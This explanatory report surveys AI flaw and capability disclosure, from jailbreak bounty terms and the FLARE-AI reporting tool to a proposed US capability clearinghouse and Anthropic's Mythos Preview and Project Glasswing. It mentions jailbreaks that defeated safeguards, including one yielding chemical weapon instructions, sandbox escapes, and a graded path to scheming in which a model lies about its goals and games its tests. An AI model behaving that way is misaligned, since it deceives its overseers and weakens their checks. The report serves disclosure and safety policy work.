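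A company's promise binds only that company. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs programs that pay researchers for reporting bugs, has therefore lobbied for wider protection. It supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and asked the US Justice Department to treat such research as it treats good-faith security research.

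The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to everyone who can act on them and set a date for publication.

### One flaw in four chatbots

A transferable flaw is one that appears in several AI systems, often because their developers used similar data or designs. In an invented example, a pharmacist in Maputo notices that a chatbot sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams when it converts prescriptions written in Portuguese, which makes the dose a thousand times too large. She tries three other companies' models and finds the same mistake.

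A tester makes up 200 prescriptions, to avoid exposing patients' records, and writes a script that puts them to each model. The first model gets 14 wrong, or 7%. With only 200 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%, so she reports the number of trials as well as the percentage. One company's terms forbid automated queries, but under the reporting scheme it has promised not to sue her or close her account over a test like this.

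She sends a single report to the center. Its staff work out who else needs it: the four developers, a company whose hospital app runs on one of the models, a website that hosts another model for download, and the supplier of the data that probably caused the mistake. They may also tell government agencies. The center then sets a publication date. Two developers retrain their models in time, a third makes its model decline such conversions, and the fourth asks for an extension, which the center helps to negotiate. The public hears about the flaw when the agreed period ends.

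The center's staff would probably find it hardest to work out whom to tell. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into products without telling the public, so nobody has a full list of the apps that inherited the flaw.

### FLARE-AI

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a demonstration version of such a reporting system, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. It is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about any general-purpose AI system and choose who should receive it.

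To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI incidents. They recorded what each system accepts, what information it collects and what happens to a report afterward. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

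The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI's form therefore has six required fields and a longer version with up to 30. The first questions are whether harm has already happened and whether someone could misuse the flaw, and the answers determine which questions come next. By default, the site does not store the finished report, which reduces the risk of theft.

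One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This arrangement resembles the coordination center in the 2025 proposal, but it relies on an organization whose main experience is with security.

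There is little evidence so far about how well FLARE-AI works. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option, and the team then fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up their handling. At its release, the demo delivered reports to only a few organizations.

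An earlier trial, at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, tested more of the process. Participants reported flaws in a model and supported their reports with statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that volunteers can produce such reports, but it could not show whether competing companies would act on them.

### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 40% ran a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a disclosure program without payment. Another 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, but 48% of those that build the underlying models did.

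The table shows how many times the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaw. A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (an outsider's instructions hidden in what the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
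| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property, and less willing to accept reports about what a model tells its user. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. This is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when the user gets help with a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

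Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% offered some form of legal protection (safe harbor), compared with 18% of the others. This may be partly because large companies write longer policies. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy but patched prompt injection flaws.

### Jailbreaks and secrecy agreements

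Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. He attached evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

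OpenAI and Anthropic ran bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply to join, and participants signed a nondisclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms barred participants in its program from disclosing even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless it consented. Unlike researchers bound only by an embargo, participants could not press the company to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it. It was also unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model had the same flaw.

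Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now:

- NDAs should keep dangerous outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Companies should publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
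- Reporting programs should run all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and defenses.

Under the proposal, an independent clearinghouse would later receive and grade the reports, notify all affected developers and relevant governments at once with a limited embargo, and pay the finders. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

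Their criticism draws on direct experience, but both men find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms for reporting them. They also suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive in 2024, but they cite no case in which a company ignored a report for that reason. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain the lack of response equally well.

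### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Anthropic moved furthest toward these proposals, after unusual pressure. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened an unpaid program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone could submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. Its program for weapons-related jailbreaks kept stricter terms, which suggests that outside pressure influenced the terms more than the severity of the danger did.

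Developers have also started work on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what a user can do, how many tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic published a draft for comment, but still graded submissions to its weapons-related bounty program by an internal standard at its sole discretion.

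OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also belonged to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed to share safety information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked them to publish how much they used the arrangement. Several developers had advised FLARE-AI, but its connections to them were unfinished at release. The large developers had adopted parts of the proposals, mainly bounties and some legal protection, without agreeing to let an independent center set publication dates.

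### Why AI flaws are harder to repair

A software flaw usually produces the same result under the same conditions, but an AI model may answer a question badly once and correctly the next time. Piao and colleagues found that some companies reject reports for this reason, including Meta, which excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced." The statistics in the 2025 proposal's report form answer this objection well, since a mistake in 14 of 200 prescriptions is clearly more than an accident.

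Checking a repair also requires statistics. Suppose the developer of the pharmacist's chatbot retrains it, but the error rate stays at 7%. If the errors are independent, a test of 20 prescriptions has a 23% chance of showing no errors (0.93 to the power of 20), while a test of 100 has a chance below 0.1%. But even if retraining cuts the error rate to 0.1%, a million conversions would produce about 1,000 dangerous errors. If an embargo is to end when the flaw is repaired, someone must first decide what error rate counts as repaired.

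People may also disagree about whether a behavior is a flaw. The report form has a field for the policy that the behavior violates, and FLARE-AI helps by showing the company's policies. Both sides can then refer to the same policy, but the company writes it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves judgments that others may dispute. These disputes could be sharper between people in different countries. A Chinese developer's policy may forbid its chatbot to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, while a user elsewhere may consider the chatbot's refusal to discuss them a flaw.

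OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty partly because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warned in its policy that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some defenses block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a developer can block the reported method while researchers keep finding others. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Reporting a jailbreak is still worthwhile, but by its publication date only that method has been blocked, and the danger from others remains.

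The problem is worse when a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Longpre and Appel propose that the center notify the websites that host models as well as the developers. A host can post a warning or offer a corrected version, which would protect a hospital that wants accurate doses but would not stop a malicious user who prefers the flawed version. FLARE-AI leaves flaws that spread when others train a model further to future work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave assume in their embargo proposal that the developer can still update the safeguards.

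### Foreign developers, researchers and governments

Longpre and Appel include "government agencies" among the center's recipients without naming any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would notify "relevant government entities", but they don't say which countries would qualify. This omission is serious because a government that learns of a jailbreak before it is fixed could use it. FLARE-AI lets the person reporting a flaw choose who receives the report. The pharmacist in Maputo could leave out CISA, for example, but some of the other recipients may forward reports to the authorities.

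Chinese developers are mostly missing from the discussion. FLARE-AI accepts reports about any company's system, but its designers consulted seven AI developers, none of them Chinese, and acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organizations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention Chinese developers. Piao and colleagues included DeepSeek and Huawei in their sample, and found that Huawei's policy did not address AI flaws.

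Foreign researchers face restrictions from the organizations that receive reports and from their own governments. Of the policies that mention AI flaws, 38% limit who may take part, and such clauses often exclude people who are from certain countries or subject to export controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which could also be used to exclude foreign researchers. China's 2021 rule bars researchers there from sending unpublished details of a flaw to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI if the flaw counts as a product vulnerability.

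The Fable 5 case also involved a Chinese model. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the report that had led to the restrictions and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic considered the behavior borderline rather than a dangerous new ability, so there may have been little to warn Moonshot about. But if a more serious flaw had also affected Moonshot's model, the company would have had the same claim to early notice as an American developer.

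Under Anthropic's draft scale, according to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or makes a harmful task substantially easier. An American company therefore has to know what Chinese models can do before it can grade a jailbreak properly, even if it never speaks to their developers.

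## A proposed clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities

The flaw-reporting schemes send reports to developers, who can correct their models. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues adapted coordinated disclosure to models that are dangerous because they work as intended. Their proposal is the most direct transfer of the practice to capability findings, and would set up a clearinghouse in the US government to collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it to people who can prepare for them. O'Brien's team developed the design through interviews with 66 experts.

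### Who reports and who receives

Anyone who finds such evidence could report it, including a developer's staff, evaluators it has hired, outside researchers and government testers. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report it by set deadlines. They would also expand the 2023 executive order's list of capabilities, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control, to include manipulating people and acting autonomously, such as by a model copying itself.

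The proposal does not set the level at which a capability becomes reportable. Instead, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, would work this out with developers and researchers. They could start from CISA's method of sorting vulnerabilities by the response they need, from "track" to "act". According to the proposal, without a shared scale, one person might use "high" for a capability that could cause ten deaths and another for one that could cause 1,000.

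The clearinghouse, called the coordinator, would judge each report's urgency and send it to a working group for that type of danger. CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the one on biological weapons. Private companies could join these groups too. No existing agency is clearly responsible for AI systems that escape human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself. If a capability threatened hundreds of lives, the president and the National Security Council would hear of it.

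O'Brien and colleagues listed four possible homes for the clearinghouse without choosing one. In a companion memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. BIS was already receiving test results from developers under the 2023 order, and it knew the companies that supply computing power. The memo would require reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would affect a few large companies. It budgets $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would have more than one a week, on subjects as different as virus design and deception.

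### A hacking capability, step by step

One of the proposal's two worked examples concerns a model that becomes much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

1. The developer notices the ability in a test partway through training and reports it to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, which verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council.
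3. Meanwhile, the developer protects the model better against theft and restricts its use.
4. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find vulnerabilities in several sectors, so that the people who run those systems can patch them.
5. Over the next year, attacks on American infrastructure succeed much less often. An adversary of the United States then builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

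A model that can find a system's weaknesses for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner, so the same capability can be used for defense. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that not every dangerous capability has a defensive use.

The example also depends on a year's head start. According to the proposal, defenders have time to prepare only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Both conditions can fail quickly if someone steals the model, the developer publishes its weights or another company catches up. In the proposal's other example, the biological design tool, forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar model within 6 to 12 months.

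### What takes the place of a patch

O'Brien and colleagues list many possible responses to a capability report. The table shows some of the main ones, with a weakness of each.

| Measure | Who takes it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development or delay release | Developer | Other developers may reach the same capability |
| Restrict who may use the model, how often and for what | Developer | A jailbreak or a stolen copy gets around the limits |
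| Protect the weights against theft | Developer and computing provider | Someone else can train a similar model |
| Refuse to host the model, or shut it down if it spreads | Computing provider | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities | Developer, agencies and security companies | Some old equipment can't be patched |
| Screen orders for dangerous DNA | Companies that make DNA | Buyers can look for a seller that does not screen |

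Measures applied to the model itself mainly give defenders time. Patches and DNA screening protect against misuse of any model, whoever built it, but they take longer and involve many more organizations. A restricted release, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, combines the two approaches by letting selected defenders use a model before others can.

A delay helps only if defenders use it well. In the biological example, the tool can design proteins that look unlike those of any known pathogen but do the same harm. DNA companies usually screen orders by comparing them with a list of known dangerous sequences, so they would miss these designs. Restricting the tool would give the companies time to develop a new screening method before the tool spread.

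### Reporting earlier signs

Under this plan, the clearinghouse might hear of a capability only once a model had it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that reporting start earlier. It divides the path to a dangerous capability into zones, each made up of simpler abilities that a model needs before it can reach the next zone. In the paper's analogy, a burglar needs to know how locks work to open a vault, and needs good hand-eye coordination to pick a lock.

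The proposal's worked example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In the mildest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. As the danger increases, it can work out that people oversee it and may limit what it does, then lie about its goals or abilities, and finally game its tests without anyone noticing. The developer would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as pre-release tests revealed one of these abilities. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached the last zone, classifying it if necessary.

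Earlier reports would give defenders more time and could catch slow progress. Several experts warned O'Brien and colleagues that a system built to notice sudden jumps may miss a danger that grows in small steps. But the first zones include abilities that nearly every good model has. For example, a model must be able to read code before it can attack software, but a report that a new model reads code would not be useful to the institute. The scheme therefore depends on choosing informative signs, and Pistillo and Stix offer their list of signs of scheming only as an illustration.

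### From mandatory reports to voluntary testing

The clearinghouse was meant to build on a requirement in the 2023 executive order that developers give the Commerce Department the results of certain safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed collecting these results every quarter. President Trump ended the requirement when he revoked the order in January 2025, soon after the clearinghouse was proposed.

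In June 2026 the US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" access. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Participation is voluntary. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

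Like the 2024 proposal, this arrangement lets the government test models itself instead of relying on the company's account. But it is much narrower, because a model that helped people design a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, says in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) that the framework should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". That would leave out the gradual progress that worried the experts in 2024.

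The order also creates a clearinghouse, probably the one now called Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse is meant to centralize information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This could include some capability findings, but the work described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* is mostly finding and validating vulnerabilities and coordinating patches. The provision closest to the 2024 plan lets the government share its model assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

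### What developers have agreed to share

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading developers agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, safety details they could not publish. Pistillo and Stix found the promise too vague to establish what companies should share or when. None of the earlier voluntary codes they reviewed required companies to share capability findings before release. In its own policy, Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its existing standard, but OpenAI's policy contained no similar promise.

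O'Brien and colleagues mention two obstacles to sharing among developers, such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies fear losing trade secrets, and they are unsure whether antitrust law allows them to share. In 2014 US authorities assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually raise antitrust problems. A similar assurance for AI capabilities would be harder to give, because competitors also learn from a report on an unreleased model what product is coming.

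*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute reports should receive other companies' information on risks and safeguards. Details of how a company built its model would go only to governments. This reciprocity rule gives developers a reason to take part and does not exclude foreign ones.

### Leaks, deterred testing and false alarms

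A collection of reports on dangerous AI would attract spies. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore omit training methods, training data and model architecture from the reports, and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. These precautions would reduce the damage from a leak, but developers would still report on the proposed form how much computing power they used and how many chips of each kind, which would help a rival estimate what it needs to catch up.

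Kolt and colleagues raise a harder problem: a company that must report its test results may test less thoroughly. They suggest legal protection for companies that report and penalties for false or incomplete reports. But a company can't misreport a test it never ran, so penalties might give its lawyers another reason to avoid tests that could reveal dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' plan for government testers is a better answer, because the testers could run the tests themselves.

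Outside researchers also face legal risks. For example, someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may commit a crime by receiving them. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to find ways around such obstacles, and to protect employees who report a capability against their employer's wishes.

Companies could also report too much, to avoid blame for leaving something out. The proposal cites the CyberTipline, an American service for reports of child sexual abuse material that has struggled to manage the reports it receives. It includes a standard form, clear thresholds, and electronic signatures that would give priority to reports from known experts. This would help with the volume of reports, but known experts can be wrong, so someone would still have to repeat the important tests.

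### How the design looks from abroad

All the agencies in the proposed working groups are American because, O'Brien and colleagues explain, most advanced developers are in the United States. They leave reporting systems for Britain and China to later research. The US government could warn allied countries through the Five Eyes, bilateral channels or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. They discuss rivals mainly as possible thieves and attackers, or as targets of export controls. The main exception is a suggestion that the United States give other states credible evidence that it will not turn a capability into a weapon.

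In the hacking example, the capability also endangers infrastructure in other countries, but the response protects only the United States. Foreign operators would benefit if the agencies reported the vulnerabilities to software makers, who could then send patches to all their users.

A rival country could reasonably see the clearinghouse as an organized way to hoard findings. Unlike ordinary CVD, the 2024 proposal sets no date for publication. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability, and it offers finders private channels partly to discourage them from going public. Delay makes sense when no defense exists, because publication would help attackers, but the lack of a deadline also lets the US government keep a finding secret for as long as it sees an advantage in doing so. Choosing BIS to receive the warnings would add to the suspicion, because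 BIS also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

The 2026 order gives rivals further grounds for suspicion, because the NSA both spies on foreign networks and decides which models the government sees first. The German report *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from heise online, interprets the order as giving the US government exclusive priority. Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together, and Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* called for published criteria, which would at least let a foreign power company check whether it could qualify.

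Pistillo and Stix give other countries a much larger role. They want AI safety institutes to alert one another when a model reaches a new zone, because a capability developed in one region can endanger others. They count China among the countries that have one. Friendly countries have already done something similar, as when the British institute shared its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart in 2024.

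For sensitive findings, Pistillo and Stix suggest using "tearlines", parts of a secret intelligence report that officials can share because they leave out sources and methods. A tearline about the hacking model could list the types of control system at risk without explaining how testers drew out the ability. But the receiving institute would have to guarantee that it could keep the information secure. The agreements that Pistillo and Stix would build on mostly connect the United States, Britain and the European Union, and American officials would probably not accept such a guarantee from a Chinese institute, even for a tearline containing only defensive advice.

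## The announcement and restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to tell the US government privately about dangerous capabilities, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced one publicly. It said that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Only organizations that Anthropic had chosen could use the model, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

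### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The company gave the model a program's source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

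The model used this simple method to find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known which of a thousand runs would succeed, so the price of finding the flaw includes all of them, up to $20,000 in total.

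*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws, since patched, in the part of the Firefox browser that runs scripts on web pages. In several hundred attempts, it turned those flaws into a working exploit only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to build an attack overnight and had a working one by morning.

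The developer ran these tests on its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found it more capable than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own.

Anthropic withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities, which had no patch yet. For some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the file in April.

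A hash cannot show that a flaw is real, so readers had to take Anthropic's word for most of its claim. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called this reliance on trust a big problem. Coordinated disclosure was partly responsible, because the bugs were the best evidence of the capability and Anthropic could not publish them without endangering users.

### Two disclosures under different rules

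Anthropic reported individual bugs privately to the software's makers, with a publication deadline that it has since shortened. It announced the capability to everyone at once, with no embargo, although a few parties had advance notice. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that many partners had already used the model for several weeks, and that Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

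Rival developers learned from the announcement that the capability was achievable and that Anthropic had not trained the model for it specifically. According to Carlini and colleagues, the capability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer making the same improvements could expect a similar result. But Anthropic did not explain how it had achieved those improvements.

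Defenders everywhere learned that they should install patches faster. A bank in Jakarta could do that without access to the model, but unlike JPMorganChase, it could not use the model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities.

### Why repair became the limit

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, gives the first detailed results. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical candidates. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

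Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate may be too high, because the company sends the flaws it considers most severe for review first, and the unreviewed ones may be less serious.

The number of patches was much smaller. The table compares Anthropic's May counts with the latest counts on its dashboard, from November. The November counts include findings from its other Claude models.

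| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The search for flaws is automatic, but most of the later steps need people. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether someone has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the report and design a patch. In May, serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

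Organizations that repair their own code have moved much faster. They can order their engineers to work on flaws, whereas Anthropic can only ask volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

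Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched 532 more of the reported flaws, or about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 that remained. The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports without independent review, and some will turn out to be wrong. The patch count also omits some patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

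By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates, but the company acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many others. Anthropic does not seem to be hoarding these flaws, since it gains no obvious advantage from the delay, but users are just as exposed as if it were. The unreported flaws would also be worth stealing, as EternalBlue was.

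### How good are the reports?

Maintainers have rated the findings as less severe than Anthropic's reviewers did. In April, experts hired by the company agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the two highest categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers usually know more about how people use their software, but they may also be inclined to play down their own bugs.

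Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as valid. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, so it overstates how many reports lead to useful work.

Unreviewed reports have done worse in at least one project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of 34 reports he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's own reviewers could not keep up, so in October it had launched a scanner that leaves this checking to maintainers who ask for it, which moves the bottleneck to them.

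VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, questions the program's value more generally. In November, Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, while its dashboard listed 629, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traced to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But defenders found these flaws first, so there would also be few attacks if the program were working, and most of the flaws it has found are still secret.

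### Who received access

All eleven launch partners besides Anthropic were based in the United States. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

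Governments had unequal access from the beginning. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that government agencies were evaluating the model's hacking abilities while European governments, banks and software companies could not test their defenses with it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reports that tests with Mythos had uncovered vulnerabilities in secret US government systems by June. Britain's institute had tested the model by then, but Germany's cybersecurity agency had only been able to talk to Anthropic about it. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that the German agency was the only one of eight European national agencies to confirm such talks.

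Access widened in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, including operators of power, water and health services, in more than 15 countries. It did not name the members or the countries. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

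Within two weeks, a US government order showed how little a foreign member could rely on this access. The order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, a later model in the series, and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the order followed a warning about Fable 5 from Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner.

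Anthropic later settled with the government and restored the models, but the shutdown had made other countries more aware of their dependence on American decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the shutdown could encourage the use of models that people can download and run themselves, including Chinese ones.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader program with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. It released another model, Mythos 5.2, on 10 November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the company's claim that this model is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

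### How China responded

Chinese companies were ineligible from the start, because in 2025 Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its services, citing US national security. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed people on the views of officials in Beijing. The officials reportedly feared that Mythos could be used as a weapon against China, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. A country that expects attacks with such a model has good reason to want it for checking its own systems, but the same access would let it look for weaknesses in American ones.

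Officials said less about Mythos in public. The foreign ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to other authorities, and the commerce ministry did not answer. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was responding to an essay by Amodei calling for continued limits on chip sales to China, so his words are weak evidence of the government's view of Glasswing. A senior Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

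Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China worried more broadly about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military.

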